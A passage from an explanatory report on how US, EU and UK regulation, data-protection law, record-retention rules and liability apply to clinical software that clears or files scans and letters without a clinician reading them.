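The FDA controls what companies may sell and claim but leaves doctors considerable freedom in how they use a device. Other rules can still require a human reader. Federal mammography rules, for example, require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images. A Californian centre that wanted to leave its lowest-scoring mammograms unread, as Bernstein and colleagues simulated, would have to deal with that rule as well as the FDA's device review.

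### The attempt to skip the FDA's review

Before selling a new triage product, a company normally files a 510(k), a submission showing that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that co-founded Annalise, petitioned the FDA to drop this step for companies that already held a clearance for similar software. The FDA published a notice of the petition in December and asked for comments. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that companies would instead have had to monitor their products after sale, train users and meet transparency requirements.

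The petition would have removed the step in which someone outside the company checks the evidence for a new product. It would not have allowed triage software to discard scans, because the existing controls on each class would have stayed in force.

The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026, arguing that it would not be in the public interest and that the law did not allow it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). In a letter quoted by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that a company with one clearance may not have the skills to test a different product. It had looked at every submission cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of these submissions came from companies that already had a clearance.

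The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. A radiologist often doesn't know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. This objection is stronger for software that discards records, because the radiologist never sees the image.

RSNA (2026), a radiologists' society with more than 52,000 members, had opposed the exemption partly because AI failures "may be silent". It argued that monitoring products after sale is not yet developed enough to replace review before sale. But it criticised the current system, in which companies often have to freeze a model once it is cleared, even if an update would keep it accurate as patients and equipment change. It wants the FDA to require plans for future updates, and to let hospitals as well as suppliers report when a product's performance changes.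 ACR, the American radiologists' professional body, asked its members about the petition, and they also put patient safety first.

Harrison.ai, by contrast, argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if every submission is held up, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. It says AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, a fraction of what is routine in Europe and Asia, and that patients in rural areas with few radiologists suffer as a result. It wants the FDA to rely more on tests of the software alone and less on studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without the software.

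The holds are consistent with both arguments, because a hold means that the FDA has asked for more information, not that the product was unsafe or the request unreasonable. But Harrison.ai's case for testing software alone depends on clinicians routinely checking the software's recommendations, so a company whose software removes the clinician can't make the same case.

Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to count time saved as a clinical benefit. This could eventually help a company seeking permission for its software to clear scans without human review, since the main benefit would be saving time. The FDA would then have to decide how many missed findings to accept for each hour of radiologist time saved.

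An earlier proposal would have permanently exempted much of the same software, but the Biden administration withdrew it in April 2021, according to ACR's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510k Exemption Proposals*.

### Text in the United States

Software that reads only text can avoid device review. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes how the FDA has interpreted them since January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about care. The professional must also be able to check the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

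Under the new guidance, unlike the 2022 version, software may summarise a radiologist's written findings and propose a specific diagnosis without counting as a device, provided a professional reviews and finalises the report. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey that this allows many uses of language models but risks professionals missing a wrong recommendation. Software that analyses images directly still counts as a device.

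A program that files a letter without anyone reading it should fail the fourth condition, because no professional sees its recommendation or the reasons for it. But the same law separately excludes software that provides "administrative support of a health care facility", such as billing and scheduling, and a supplier could describe sorting letters as administrative support. Whether the FDA would agree probably depends on how far the software judges what a letter means for a patient's treatment.

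Federal rules for record systems could have given hospitals some of the missing information. Companies seeking federal certification had to test their designs with doctors and nurses, and a newer rule introduced "model cards", which let clinicians see how a supplier had developed and tested an AI tool. The Trump administration has proposed dropping both requirements. HealthDay reported in May 2026 that public comment had closed in February and that the proposal was still going through the regulatory process.

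The administration says few clinicians used the model cards. It expects lighter rules to bring more competition to a market where two suppliers serve over 70% of hospitals. Ryan Howells, a consultant to digital health companies, says the old rules burdened record systems too heavily. The American Hospital Association wants to keep the cards because hospitals struggle to find out how AI tools work. Leigh Burchell, an executive at a record-system company, reads the testing proposal as still requiring companies to do the tests, but not to report the results.

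Neither rule ever required anyone to read a record before software discarded it. But the loss of user testing could affect discards, because tests with doctors might catch design faults like the drop-down list in Spokane. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health says "there is currently no safeguard in place" at the federal level for software that writes clinical notes.

### A scan in the European Union

European regulators have gone further than the FDA in letting software report chest X-rays and mammograms without human review. Oxipit already had a CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that it was certified to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Vara's product is in Class IIb, the second-highest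 risk class, so an independent body had to assess it.

A certificate lets Vara sell the product, but national rules may still require a person to read every image.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

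Article 14 does not generally require a person to look at each record. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm each match. Legislators evidently chose not to require a similar check of every output from medical software. A hospital could therefore argue that it meets Article 14 by having a trained supervisor, checking a sample of discarded records and providing an off switch. Critics could reply that staff cannot override decisions they have no reason to look at.

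The duty covers two groups of clinical systems. The first is AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment, which includes most software that interprets scans. The second is systems that the Act lists by use, including those that triage emergency patients or rank emergency calls. A program that sorts a clinic's ordinary letters might belong to neither group. A simple program that files every missed-appointment letter would be outside both, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote.

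Neither group has to comply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The previous dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

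Digital-rights groups such as EDRi opposed the delay. Device makers have complained that the Act duplicates the medical device rules they already follow. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties, so the 2028 date may matter less for devices.

### Decisions with nobody involved

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Sorting clinical records always uses health data, so hospitals may automate such decisions fully only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

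A hospital can't be sure how this applies to discards. Software that closes a message from a patient with chest pain plainly has a significant effect on the patient, while filing a duplicate letter has hardly any. The hospital doesn't know in advance which discards will matter, so it makes little sense to ask for consent only from the patients whose letters do. It would also be hard to argue that filing a letter is not a decision about the patient, because the hospital bought the software to decide who needs a clinician's attention.

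Adding a clerk to the process may not stop a decision from counting as automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German company's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a practice whose staff nearly always file what the software marks "file" might be making automated decisions even though a person clicks the button.

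The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided they tell people, let them challenge the result and let them ask for a person to intervene. The government wanted to make automation easier, while campaigners such as the Open Rights Group objected that people would lose protection. Less has changed for hospitals than either side implies, because decisions that use health data remain under restrictions close to the old ones.

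The new Act also clarifies that a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Approving hundreds of discards an hour from a list of senders and dates would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

The right to challenge a decision also works badly for discards, because patients rarely know that one has happened and can't learn of it from a general notice that the practice uses AI.

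### A letter in a British practice

The UK's rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off each X-ray report, but they don't apply to letters. For letters, the first question is whether the software is a medical device, which depends on the purpose the manufacturer states.

In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out which software that listens to consultations counts as a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital and regional leaders that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, summarises the MHRA's position. Products that support diagnosis or treatment, or that take automated clinical actions, are medical devices, but some products intended only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not.

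The guidance covers voice products, so it does not settle the status of software that files incoming post. Its reasoning applies only in part, because the exempt products produce drafts for a clinician to review, while no clinician reviews letters that a program files unread. However, a supplier can argue that filing is an office task clerks have always done, so software that does it is not a medical device.

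A supplier can also keep its product classed as administrative software, rather than as a medical device, by specifying human review in the instructions. Suppose its software suggests which letters to file, for staff to confirm, and a practice confirms the suggestions in batches of fifty. The intended purpose still includes human review, and the supplier has formally done nothing wrong, but the software is effectively making the decisions. If it wrongly files a letter about a possible cancer, the patient is harmed just as if a device had misread a scan, even though no device regulator has assessed the software.

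Even if the MHRA treated such software as a medical device, the software might not need outside assessment. The CQC explains that developers self-certify products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and that formal assessment starts only at Class IIa.

Two NHS safety standards fill some of the gap because they apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the developer to assess the clinical risks of its product. DCB0160 requires the organisation that uses the product to do the same and to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a senior, professionally registered clinician trained in digital safety, but a small practice can use someone from outside the practice.

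For letters, the officer would enter a hazard in a log, such as "a letter that needs action is filed unread". The practice would note possible causes, such as a blank action box or a letter matched to the wrong patient, rate how likely and how serious the harm is, and list its precautions. The officer would then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone therefore has to think about missed letters before the software goes live, which NHS SBS's managers did not do with their boxes of post. But the standards set no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of discarded letters to audit, so two practices could install the same program, accept very different risks and both comply.

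CQC inspectors also expect a practice to show, through audits or incident logs, that AI is a support tool and does not replace human oversight. A practice that let AI file letters without any sampling would struggle to show this. However, CQC says a practice may reasonably assume that a tool on an NHS procurement list meets the developer's standards, and suppliers of voice products certify themselves for the NHS's national registry.

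Treating administrative software more lightly is sensible because assessing every program that handles a letter would be slow and expensive. NHS England calls this approach risk-proportionate. Its weakness is that the level of scrutiny depends on the software's label instead of its actual risk. A program that drafts letters for a doctor to correct and one that files the doctor's incoming letters may both be labelled "administrative", but only the second can keep the doctor from seeing a letter about a possible cancer.

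### Deletion and retention

Even perfectly accurate software may not delete a record before the legal minimum period ends. The periods vary by country and by type of record:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| US hospital records, under Medicare's conditions | 5 years |
| US mammograms | 5 years, or 10 if the patient has no more at that centre |
| Adult hospital records in England | 8 years after the patient was last seen |
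| GP records in England | 10 years after the patient's death |
| Treatment records in Germany | 10 years after treatment ends |

Many American states require longer retention, and children's records usually have their own rules. Software that deletes a patient's letter after a month would therefore break the rules in any of these places, even if the letter was worthless.

Retention rules preserve the evidence of a miss but don't require anyone to read the letter. They also cover only what counts as part of the patient's record, which may exclude a drug alert that never reached the screen or an order stuck in a queue. In Europe, the GDPR prohibits organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A hospital that wants to archive every suppressed alert should therefore write down why, and being able to trace harmed patients is a good reason.

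Hospitals may delete the log of why software discarded a record long before they delete the record itself. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In many European countries, women wait two years between mammograms. If software cleared a mammogram and cancer appeared 18 months later, a hospital that had kept its logs for only six months would still have the image but might not be able to show which version of the software cleared it or what score it gave.

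### Who is liable for an unread record?

A hospital cannot avoid liability by calling the software administrative. The closest English case is *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. A receptionist in an emergency department told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held that the hospital owed him a duty not to give misleading information, and that the receptionist's lack of medical training made no difference. A court would probably take a similar view if software closed a message with false reassurance.

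An injured patient must still prove that the hospital acted unreasonably and that someone who read the record in time would have prevented the harm. A hospital that had tested the software, checked a sample of the records it discarded and acted on the findings would have a much better defence than one that had trusted the supplier's figures. Using software outside its stated purpose weakens the defence, and CQC warns that practices that do so take on "significantly more risk". An American hospital that stopped reading scans that its triage software had not flagged would have to explain why it ignored the words "not intended to rule out".

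Responsibility can also be divided. Under NHS standards, the hospital doctor who orders a test is responsible for following up its result, so a GP practice whose software files the result unread may share the blame with the hospital. NHS England's letter on voice products makes users responsible for checking anything the software generates before they rely on it. That rule works for a drafted note, but a letter that software files unread has no user to check it, so responsibility falls on whoever decided that nobody needed to read it.

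The supplier may be liable too, though patients have found it difficult to hold suppliers liable. In the United States, a company whose device went through the FDA's full approval process, as AutoPap did, has strong protection against negligence claims under state law, but a 510(k) clearance gives much less protection. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the patient to prove one. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so software that a hospital already uses may stay under the old rules.
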